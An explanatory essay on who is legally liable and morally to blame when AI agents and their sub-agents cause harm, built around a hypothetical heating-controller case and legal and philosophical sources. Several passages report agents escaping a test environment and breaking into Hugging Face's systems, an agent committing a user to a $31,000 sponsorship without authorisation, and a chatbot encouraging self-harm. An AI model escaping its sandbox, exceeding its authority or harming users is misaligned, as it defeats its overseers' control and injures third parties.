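The developer has never seen the block of flats, but it can test its model on thousands of tasks and learn from many customers' complaints, so it is well placed to discover that its agents tend to leave out limits that nobody mentioned. The property firm knows the building and the local winters, and it can check whether the agents need approval to change a setting, but it may know little about how the model tends to behave. So the developer could more easily foresee the bad setting, while the firm was better placed to foresee its effects. Each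 may claim that it didn't know what the other knew. The controller's maker has less of an excuse, because a person could also send a dangerously low setting by mistake.

The upstream agent has no legal duty to foresee harm, but what it could predict may be evidence of what the companies could have foreseen. Suppose an investigator asks the same version of the model what could go wrong with a heating script that has no minimum temperature, and it immediately mentions frozen pipes. Either company could then have got that warning by asking the model. The investigator should give the model only the information available before the accident, because negligence law judges defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time.

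According to the Restatement's commentary, earlier incidents can make a previously unforeseeable risk foreseeable. Better evidence can have the same effect, as a second lawsuit over the Sydney fire showed. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), the owners of two damaged ships persuaded the Privy Council that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. The court considered how serious a fire would be and how easily the crew could have prevented it, and this time held the operators liable.

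A developer's test results could have a similar effect. If 30 of 1,000 heating scripts in a test had no minimum temperature, the developer could hardly claim afterwards that the omission was unforeseeable, and neither could the property firm if the developer had shared the results with it. This gives companies some reason to avoid learning about their agents' faults, though less than it may seem, because a company that skips the tests a careful competitor would run is still responsible for what they would have shown.

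Foreseeability also depends on timing. If an accident happened in another building after the upstream agent wrote the script, it would not make writing the script careless, but it could make leaving it running careless. In *Thompson*, the court noted that the homeowners were at home for hours after the storm and did not find the trampoline on the road. The property firm, by comparison, had weeks to check the script.

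### Intended access and unintended damage

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, or self-copying program, onto the internet in November 1988. He wanted to expose weaknesses in computer security without disrupting anyone's work. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally moved on if it did. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computer. Copies piled up, and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

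A jury convicted Morris under a federal law against intentionally accessing certain computers without authorisation and thereby causing a loss of at least $1,000. He argued on appeal that the government also had to prove that he intended the damage. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but in the 1986 version Congress put "intentionally" before the access only, so the damage did not have to be intentional. Kerr (2003) notes that another federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in 1996.

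The court was interpreting a criminal statute, so it did not have to decide whether the damage was foreseeable. In a negligence claim, Morris would probably have lost on foreseeability. He knew that multiple copies could crash a computer, which is why he made the worm check for existing copies. He misjudged the extent of the harm rather than its kind, and under Lord Reid's rule that is no defence.

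The heating case involves no unauthorised access, because the property firm allowed both agents to use the controller, so a charge like the one against Morris would fail however much damage the agents did. Suppose the sub-agent had also guessed the password to a neighbouring building's controller and frozen that building too. A prosecutor relying on the law in *Morris* would have to show that someone intended the access, but not the damage. Morris had designed his worm to guess passwords, but if nobody at either company had told or designed the agents to break in, the prosecutor would have no one to charge, since the sub-agent is not a legal person. The neighbours could claim negligence without proving intent, but they would have to show that a careful company would have foreseen that an agent with network access might enter systems it had no permission to use.

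## Finding the person or company that is liable

To recover their $100,000, the tenants in the heating case need a legal claim against a particular person or company. They might argue that a company was careless (negligence), that it sold something defective (product liability), or that it is legally responsible for a wrong someone else committed (vicarious liability). These claims all predate AI systems that can make things, and an AI-created intermediary complicates each in a different way.

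Claimants can combine strict product liability and negligence claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, lists both kinds of claim for defective design and for failure to warn.

### Negligence

A person suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, regards negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

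The intermediary complicates breach more than any other element of the claim. The upstream agent left out a minimum temperature, which looks careless, but an agent owes no legal duty that it could breach. The tenants therefore have to find a careless human decision behind the omission. This is fairly easy against the property firm, which let the agents send any setting, and against the controller's maker, whose device accepted any setting. If the developer was careless, it was in how it trained and tested the model, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own files.

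Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. He does not expect many victims to lose because of it, since egregious behaviour by a model usually means there is carelessness to discover. But discovering it costs money, which lowers settlements and deters some people from suing. He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow something similar in cases such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

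A court could identify a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violated clear safety expectations, or whether it went against the developer's intentions. The doctrine would probably help the tenants more in variant B, where an agent chose a dangerous setting on a freezing night. In variant A, the script ran as written, and the model's contribution was an omission weeks earlier. A judge might hesitate to call the omission a clear malfunction if human programmers often make the same mistake.

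Negligence law also covers some kinds of loss poorly. Suppose a billing agent had tricked the tenants into paying for heating they never received. Courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial loss or purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so the tenants might have no negligence claim against the developer, however careless it had been. Ramakrishnan calls this a remedial black hole. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as intentional wrongs or crimes if a person did them.

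### The case for strict liability

Many legal scholars would prefer to hold AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. American law already does this for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock, and some scholars would add advanced AI to that category. According to Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, David Vladeck has suggested that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate the harms of advanced AI.

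One argument for strict liability is that victims would no longer need the developer's files to show carelessness. Another is that developers would have more reason to limit where their agents are used. Suppose reasonable testing reduces the yearly damage from a developer's heating agents from $5 million to $1 million. A developer that does the testing owes nothing under negligence, and the tenants bear the remaining $1 million, whereas under strict liability the developer pays it. The developer would then gain by keeping its agents out of buildings where the damage would exceed the earnings.

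Ramakrishnan objects that under strict liability, developers would pay for all the harm but receive only some of the benefit. Suppose a model that finds security flaws earns its developer $800,000 a year and saves $3 million for people who never pay for it, but also leads to $1 million of damage that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The developer loses $200,000 a year and will probably withdraw the model, although it does far more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can consider the wider benefits when deciding how much care was reasonable.

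This is a good argument for models with many uses and many beneficiaries. It is weaker for a heating agent, whose benefits go mostly to the firm that pays for it, while the tenants bear the risk without having chosen the agent. Ramakrishnan does not think any liability rule is enough alone. Fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that hardly anyone else can study, so he also wants regulators to check how developers investigate and disclose them.

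### Defective products and components

In American law, a product liability claim requires a commercial seller, a product that was defective when it left the seller's hands, and an injury or damage to property other than the product caused by the defect. A defect may be a departure from the intended design, an unreasonably dangerous design, or a missing warning. For the last two, courts often ask much the same questions as in negligence cases, such as whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

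According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. A federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Even if software is a product, the tenants have to decide which software to base their claim on. Nobody sold the heating script, which the agent wrote for one building, so the tenants would do better to treat the agent as the product and the script as evidence that the agent is defective. The alternative design might be an agent that asks for safe limits before it writes anything to a heating controller. This design would be cheap to build, and an engineer could test whether it would have prevented the damage to the pipes.

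The developer may have sold only the model to another company, which built the agent around it. Under the American Law Institute's rule for components, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. A developer could compare its model to steel, which is harmless until someone builds an unsafe bridge with it. The tenants could reply that a habit of leaving out safety limits is a defect in the model itself. Running the model inside several companies' agents would help show who is right, because a flaw in the model should appear in most of them.

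The controller is a physical device that somebody sold, so product law plainly applies to it. If a safer controller would have blocked the low setting and cost little more, the tenants' simplest product claim may be against a company that had nothing to do with AI.

Product liability also requires a sale or other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan points out that it will therefore exclude harm from models that developers use only internally, stolen models and many open-source releases.

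### Vicarious liability and sub-agents

Vicarious liability would help the tenants in variant B, because they would not have to prove that the firm itself was careless. But an employer is liable only for a tort, or civil wrong, that an employee commits within the scope of the job. The sub-agent was doing the firm's work, but it is not a legal person and so cannot commit a tort. The rule therefore applies only by analogy.

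The analogy with employment is hard to apply. A court would have to decide whether the sub-agent was "careless", and it is unclear whether to compare it with a competent heating engineer or with other AI agents. The court would also have to decide who counts as the employer. When a staffing agency lends a worker to a factory, courts ask who had the right to control the act that caused the harm. In variant B that was mostly the property firm, which could have limited the settings available to the sub-agent, although the developer's training influenced how the sub-agent selected them.

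Under human agency law, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency*, an agent may appoint a subagent only with the authority of the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. If the agent had that authority, the principal is responsible for the subagent's conduct, and the agent is also responsible to the principal for it.

In variant B, a court applying these rules would ask whether the property firm had authorised the upstream agent to start others. The firm may never have considered the question, because the feature was on by default. If the firm gave no such authority, responsibility would normally stop at the upstream agent, which cannot pay. A court could avoid that result by treating the firm's decision to use software that starts sub-agents as authority to start them. This seems fair if the developer told its customers about the feature, but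 less fair if it added the feature later without telling them.

Courts can sometimes hold the company behind an AI system liable without relying on vicarious liability. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for a discount its website's chatbot had wrongly promised, but a Canadian tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, cites this decision as support for treating AI systems as tools rather than as responsible actors. The reasoning works well for information on a company's own website. It is less helpful in variant B, where the tenants could sue several companies and each could describe the sub-agent as part of another's system.

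### Drift, tool use and collaborative planning

Yao proposes to choose between these doctrines by examining how the person and the AI system were working together at the harmful step:

| Relationship | What it means | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A person controls each step | Defective products and warnings |
| Collaborative planning, AI acts | A person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | Independent contractors |
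| Collaborative planning, person acts | The AI gives advice and a person carries it out | Professional malpractice and misleading advice |
| Autonomous drift | The AI pursues an aim that nobody gave it | An employee's frolic, then strict product liability |

One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. Yao treats this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship served the man's goal, even though he had not authorised it. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work, so Yao would place liability mainly on the company that let the agent make large commitments without asking the user.

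When an agent drifts, the user is not liable because the agent has left the shared task. In Yao's example, a companion chatbot gradually encourages a vulnerable user to self-harm, although nothing the user asked for led to this. The developer is strictly liable for selling a system that could depart from its task without checking.

Yao would have courts classify a case by using the log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Do stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Did the agent have permission for the step? And did the step cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting third parties, without anyone confirming it? In variant B the answer to all four is yes, so it is collaborative planning with a missing confirmation. Variant A falls in the same category if the harmful step is writing the script, because that also served the firm's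 goal.

Yao's approach distinguishes doing the job badly from doing a different job, which saying "the AI did it" does not. But the contractor analogy fits the heating case awkwardly. A human contractor can be sued and carry insurance, and the law does not usually pass a contractor's liability to whoever trained them. Yao compares the developer to someone who gives a contractor dangerous tools without any limits. In variant B, the property firm also did this by letting the agents send any setting. The firm therefore resembles both the client, who is not to blame under the analogy, and the supplier of the tools, who is.

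The sorting questions also depend on the aims recorded in the agent's log. Developers would be strictly liable for drift, so they would benefit if their agents plausibly explained every step as serving the user's goal. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective, but that does not help when a log is complete and full of misleading explanations. Yao accepts that chains of agents will complicate the evidence further.

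Yao also suggests a standard of care for developers. A "reasonable agent" would ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A confirmation step might have prevented the damage in variant B, but only if someone at the firm had read the request. Yao concedes that people may get used to such requests and approve them automatically.

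### California's rule against blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot defend against any of these claims by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, which has been in force since January 2026.

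The section does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence of the comparative fault of another "person or entity". A company can argue, for example, that the pipes would have burst anyway, that a careful company would not have foreseen the danger, or that someone else was also to blame.

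The section bars defendants from arguing that a sub-agent made a decision by itself, but it allows the similar argument that nobody could have predicted what the sub-agent would do, which may be a defence. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill in May 2025, the text did not list the defences that would survive. The committee quoted an earlier analysis, which suggested that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. That reading now seems too broad, because the final text expressly protects evidence about foreseeability. A better reading is that an AI system's independence does not by itself excuse a company, but what the company could have known still matters.

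The rule may have little practical effect. The committee noted that nobody in California appeared to have used the barred defence and that it would probably have failed. But the rule saves claimants from having to argue against it, and it prevents a company from telling a jury that its agent was the real culprit.

In variant A, neither the developer nor the property firm could argue in its defense that the agent wrote the script without human direction. The script may be too simple to count as AI under the section, which requires a system that infers how to generate its outputs, but the agent clearly counts, and the tenants would be alleging that the agent caused the harm through the script. In variant B, the developer could not use the sub-agent's independence as a defense, but it could argue that the firm was careless to allow any setting. The controller's maker did not develop, modify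 or use the AI, so on the wording of the section it could still blame the sub-agent.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has relied on product liability instead. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Each member state must write the directive into its own law.

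The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a company's servers, while American courts have left that question open. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, what other products it might connect to, and whether it can continue learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Abungu wants American courts to take a similar approach.

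Several rules matter especially when harm passes through an intermediary.

**Continuing control.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers certainly can. In variant B, the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its software became unsafe only after the firm began using it.

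If a product defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. For example, if an AI agent delegates work to a sub-agent that runs on another company's model, the first agent's developer would remain fully liable as long as its own product was defective and helped to cause the damage.

**Presumptions.** Once claimants have made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult,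 claimants need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

In variant A, the tenants would probably have to rely on the rule about technical complexity, because a script that runs as written is not an obvious malfunction. They could show that a defect was likely by rerunning the agent and counting how often it left out a minimum temperature. If they established the defect, a court would presume causation, since burst pipes are a typical result of heating without a minimum temperature. In variant B, lowering the heating on a freezing night looks more like an obvious malfunction, unless the developer can show that the firm's instructions encouraged it.

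| Defendant and law | Variant A: the script alone | Variant B: the sub-agent lowers the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, California | Cannot rely on the agent's autonomy. Can dispute foreseeability | The same, and can blame the firm for allowing any setting |
| Property firm, California | Cannot rely on the agent's autonomy. Can argue that trusting the agent was reasonable | The same, but the open permissions weaken that argument |
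| Developer, EU directive | Liable without fault if the agent was defective. The tenants probably need the rule on technical complexity | The same, but a presumed defect is more likely |
| Property firm, EU directive | Usually not covered, because it only used the product | The same, unless it substantially modified the agent and then put it into service |

Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, and they cannot claim for property that they use exclusively for work. The tenants could therefore claim for their ruined furniture, but the firm could not claim for its building. The directive also does not make the firm liable merely for using the agent. To hold the firm liable as a user, the tenants would have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually requires fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such fault claims easier in AI cases,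 but withdrew it in 2025.

A developer can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to establish for an omission that ordinary testing reveals.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

The first important tests of these ideas arose from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

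OpenAI was using the agents internally, so this is the kind of case that Ramakrishnan expected product liability not to cover. The two lawsuits rely on other legal theories.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. The case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to access them. It brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, and cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents.

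LASST is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit. To be allowed to sue, LASST must show that it was itself injured. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, for this, the group relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

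Section 1714.46 will probably help LASST less than it may seem, because the computer crime law requires that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a rule against blaming the AI does not prove what any human knew. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint addresses this requirement by alleging that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding knowledge of something one strongly suspects. Evidence of what staff knew about earlier escapes will therefore matter more than the agents' conduct. OpenAI could also argue that section 1714.46 concerns harm to the plaintiff, and that LASST chose to spend the hours it now counts as harm.

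California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November. His complaint focuses on OpenAI's own decisions, so it depends less on attributing the agents' acts to the company. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

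One of California's legal theories against OpenAI is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. The state's other theory is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation.

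*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit. The company's spokesperson said the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. Neither point fully answers the suit, because an industry-wide problem may still be a nuisance and later improvements do not show that the earlier precautions were adequate.

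LASST's complaint was newly filed when it was reported in early October, as was California's in mid-November, and neither case had a ruling at the time. Even if both succeed, they may not determine who must compensate the victim of an AI agent, because neither plaintiff is the company that the agents attacked.

### Two proposals in Congress

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Democratic Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

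The Hawley-Murphy bill covers a narrower kind of harm but more defendants, and it adds criminal penalties. It directly addresses incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not help the tenants in the heating case, because the agents there had permission to use the controller. Trahan's proposal is more relevant to the tenants because they are third parties with no contract with the developer, but it would not obviously help them against the property firm. In early October, the Hawley-Murphy bill was before Congress and Trahan's proposal was still a draft.

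## Judging who is morally to blame

Under the EU directive, the developer in the heating case might have to pay the tenants even if everyone who worked there had been careful, so its payment would not show that anyone deserved blame. Blaming someone here means judging that it would be fitting for the victims to be angry with that person and for that person to feel guilty.

In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) lists conditions that together are enough to make someone morally responsible for an act. The person controls the act directly, knows what they are doing, understands its moral significance, can feel and understand attitudes such as guilt and indignation, and has motives that are their own, not implanted by someone who bypassed their reasoning. Shorter lists usually mention control, knowledge and the capacity to respond to reasons.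 People can also be to blame for what they did in ignorance if they should have known better.

### The conditions applied to variant B

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can itself be to blame, so for the developer and the property firm, the table covers the people who made the decisions.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Capacity to respond to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the developer | Over training and default limits, but not over this building | Could have learned from tests that agents leave out safety limits | Yes |
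| Staff at the property firm | Over the agents' permissions, and over the script for several weeks | Knew the building and its winters, but perhaps not that a sub-agent existed | Yes |
| Upstream agent | Over the script and the sub-agent's task | Could probably have explained how pipes freeze, but did not apply this | Disputed |

The firm's staff are the easiest to blame. Someone there let software send any setting to a heating system in winter, and nobody checked on it for weeks. That person was careless, which deserves less blame than wanting the pipes to burst. Whether the developer's staff are to blame depends on what they knew. They share the blame if their tests had shown agents leaving out safety limits and they released the model without a warning, but they may not be to blame at all if they had tested carefully and found nothing.

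The upstream agent seems to meet the conditions of control and knowledge at least in part. A chess program also controls its moves and stores a great deal of information, yet nobody resents it for winning. Whether the upstream agent can be to blame therefore depends mostly on the condition in the last column.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Suppose the developer had tested its agents well and the firm had set sensible limits, but the sub-agent had found a way around them that no one could have expected. Blame would seem due, because the sub-agent would have chosen to do something harmful, but no person would meet the conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

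The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
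2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer has this control. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who relies on it accepts responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
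4. For some of the harm such machines cause, it would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concludes that morality and law have to address the gap.

The move to the fourth claim is the weak step. The manufacturer could have predicted that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people, even though it could not have predicted that the lift would strand this executive on this day. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the danger. He treats this as a different point, but it is probably the main one for most victims.

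Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It makes no targeting error and has its own reasons, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates.

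The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Even if they gave no warning, a truly autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after they leave home.

Sparrow argues that the more a weapon really chooses its target, the less fair it is to hold the commanding officer responsible for that choice. The officer resembles someone who fires long-range artillery and accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, except that a shell does not choose its target.

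Sparrow thinks that holding the machine responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move others to sympathy. He doubts that any machine will ever suffer in this way. Since he finds none of the candidates for responsibility suitable, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the commander does not fully control what happens, but the child does not understand enough to be responsible for it. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain in this intermediate position for the foreseeable future. The sub-agent in variant B is probably in the same position.

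The comparison with child soldiers also counts against Sparrow's argument. When a commander sends children into battle, most people blame him for what the children do, and they blame him more because children cannot be trusted with such decisions. Sparrow would reply that the commander is being blamed for things he did not control, but he did control whether to arm the children. The comparison with parents is even weaker, because parents raise children to live their own lives, while a developer sells an agent to do other people's work and can usually change or withdraw it.

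### Three replies

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that the gap argument exaggerates how independent these machines are. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, but other people chose the goals, and somebody can stop the car or update its software. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary, so the adult is the one responsible.

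Nyholm also points out that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. Someone who switches on dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the damage, even though they could not have predicted it. A responsibility gap arises only if the machine is an agent acting independently of people. He thinks that today's cars and military robots do not act this way.

Nyholm would identify the people responsible by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works. In variant B, the property firm could have stopped the sub-agent, was best placed to watch it, and had set the goal of saving money. The developer probably best understood how the agents behave. But nobody was supervising the sub-agent, and the firm may not have known that it existed.

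Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of advanced robots and could not stop them. Since the attack on Hugging Face, such a loss of control is no longer only hypothetical. But losing control is often somebody's fault. For example, a firm that stops supervising its agents to save money cannot use the lack of supervision as an excuse.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that those who see a gap focus too narrowly on finding someone to resent or punish. People can still demand an explanation, judge what an act reveals about whoever did it, and correct the system. This is a good reason not to treat every case without a culprit as a moral crisis. But it partly changes the subject, because a victim who wants to know whom to blame may not be satisfied to hear that engineers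 have corrected the model.

A third possibility is that someone could take responsibility willingly. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2025) argues that people have the power to do this, much as they have the power to make promises. Promising to help a friend move house creates an obligation that did not exist before. In the same way, Kiener argues, someone involved in a harm can make themselves answerable for it, even if they were not at fault. They would then owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and precautions against a repeat.

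Kiener does not think people can make themselves blameworthy by volunteering for blame. If a manager at the property firm did nothing wrong, asking for blame does not make the tenants' resentment fitting, any more than asking to be hated makes a person deserve hatred. A manager who takes responsibility in Kiener's sense accepts duties towards the tenants. Only people who had some part in developing or using the system can do this, since an apology from a stranger would mean little and might be insulting.

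Victims often want somebody to treat what happened to them as more than a technical fault, and the proposal gives them that. But it depends on somebody being willing to take responsibility. After one of its self-driving cars hit a bus in 2016, Google admitted that "we clearly bear some responsibility". A few months later a man died in a Tesla driving on autopilot, and Tesla stressed that the customer is always in control and responsible. Kiener thinks that taking responsibility can sometimes be a duty, and that an organisation could make it a condition of certain jobs. The property firm could, for example, require whoever switches on an agent to answer to the tenants for what it does.

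### What a second AI-made link adds

Most of this debate concerns cases with one machine between the people and the harm. Variant B has two, and no one read the task that the upstream agent gave the sub-agent.

Matthias anticipated something like this in discussing genetic programming, where a computer generates many programs, keeps the ones that work best and varies them, so no human writes the finished program. He describes the result as an extra layer of machine-generated code between the programmer and the product. Matthias argues that the programmer loses even the minimal control they have with a neural network, where they at least choose its structure and what its inputs and outputs mean. He also notes that an agent may act where its creator cannot observe it, so the creator learns of a fault only much later.

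The second link therefore makes the people involved less likely to meet the conditions for blame, especially knowledge. The firm's staff could have read the script, but they may not have known there was a sub-agent with instructions they should read. If the upstream agent had started ten more sub-agents, the staff would have known less about each one.

A longer chain does not, however, give the people at its start a new kind of excuse. Sparrow's argument relies on the machine having enough autonomy to put an act outside human control. If one agent lacks that autonomy, passing the work to another agent of the same kind does not obviously create it. If the firm's staff switched delegation on, or the developer's staff made it the default, their ignorance of what a particular sub-agent was doing also results partly from that choice. They have a better excuse if the upstream agent started the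 sub-agent despite a setting meant to prevent it.

The second link also makes the upstream agent a candidate for blame. It created and instructed the sub-agent, so its role is roughly that of Sparrow's programmer and commander combined. This makes no difference to the tenants if AI systems cannot be to blame. If they can, the upstream agent might be more to blame than the sub-agent, which received a vague task and no weather forecast.

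### Makers who design a wrongdoer

Sparrow worries that an agent's autonomy might excuse its maker. A thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele raises the opposite worry, that the maker's plans might excuse the agent. Mele uses it to challenge compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, that is, even if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every choice.

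In Mele's story, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, atom by atom in a woman called Mary, having worked out that it will grow into a man who brings the event about. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is sane, well informed and self-controlled. He thinks the matter over, judges that the act is best and does it, just as Diana planned. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument that Mele builds on this story:

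1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of any normal person in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

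Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases in which a man, Professor Plum, kills a person called White. In the first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, scientists secretly control Plum's decisions by stimulating his brain, although he still meets the conditions that compatibilists set for responsibility. In the second, he is programmed at the start of his life. In the third, strict training in his community shapes him, and in the fourth, he has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, that no difference between one case and the next affects his responsibility, and that he is therefore not responsible in the last.

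Compatibilists can reply by accepting that the designed person is responsible. Fischer begins with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails and who have a son, Ernie, who does something thirty years later. Fischer then changes the story in steps. First the couple want a child, then they want a child with particular traits, and finally they conceive him at that exact moment because they believe it will lead to this act. None of these changes seems to affect whether Ernie is responsible as an adult. In another version, a random-number generator determines whether a robot will implant the zygote, and Fischer sees no difference if Diana implants it instead.

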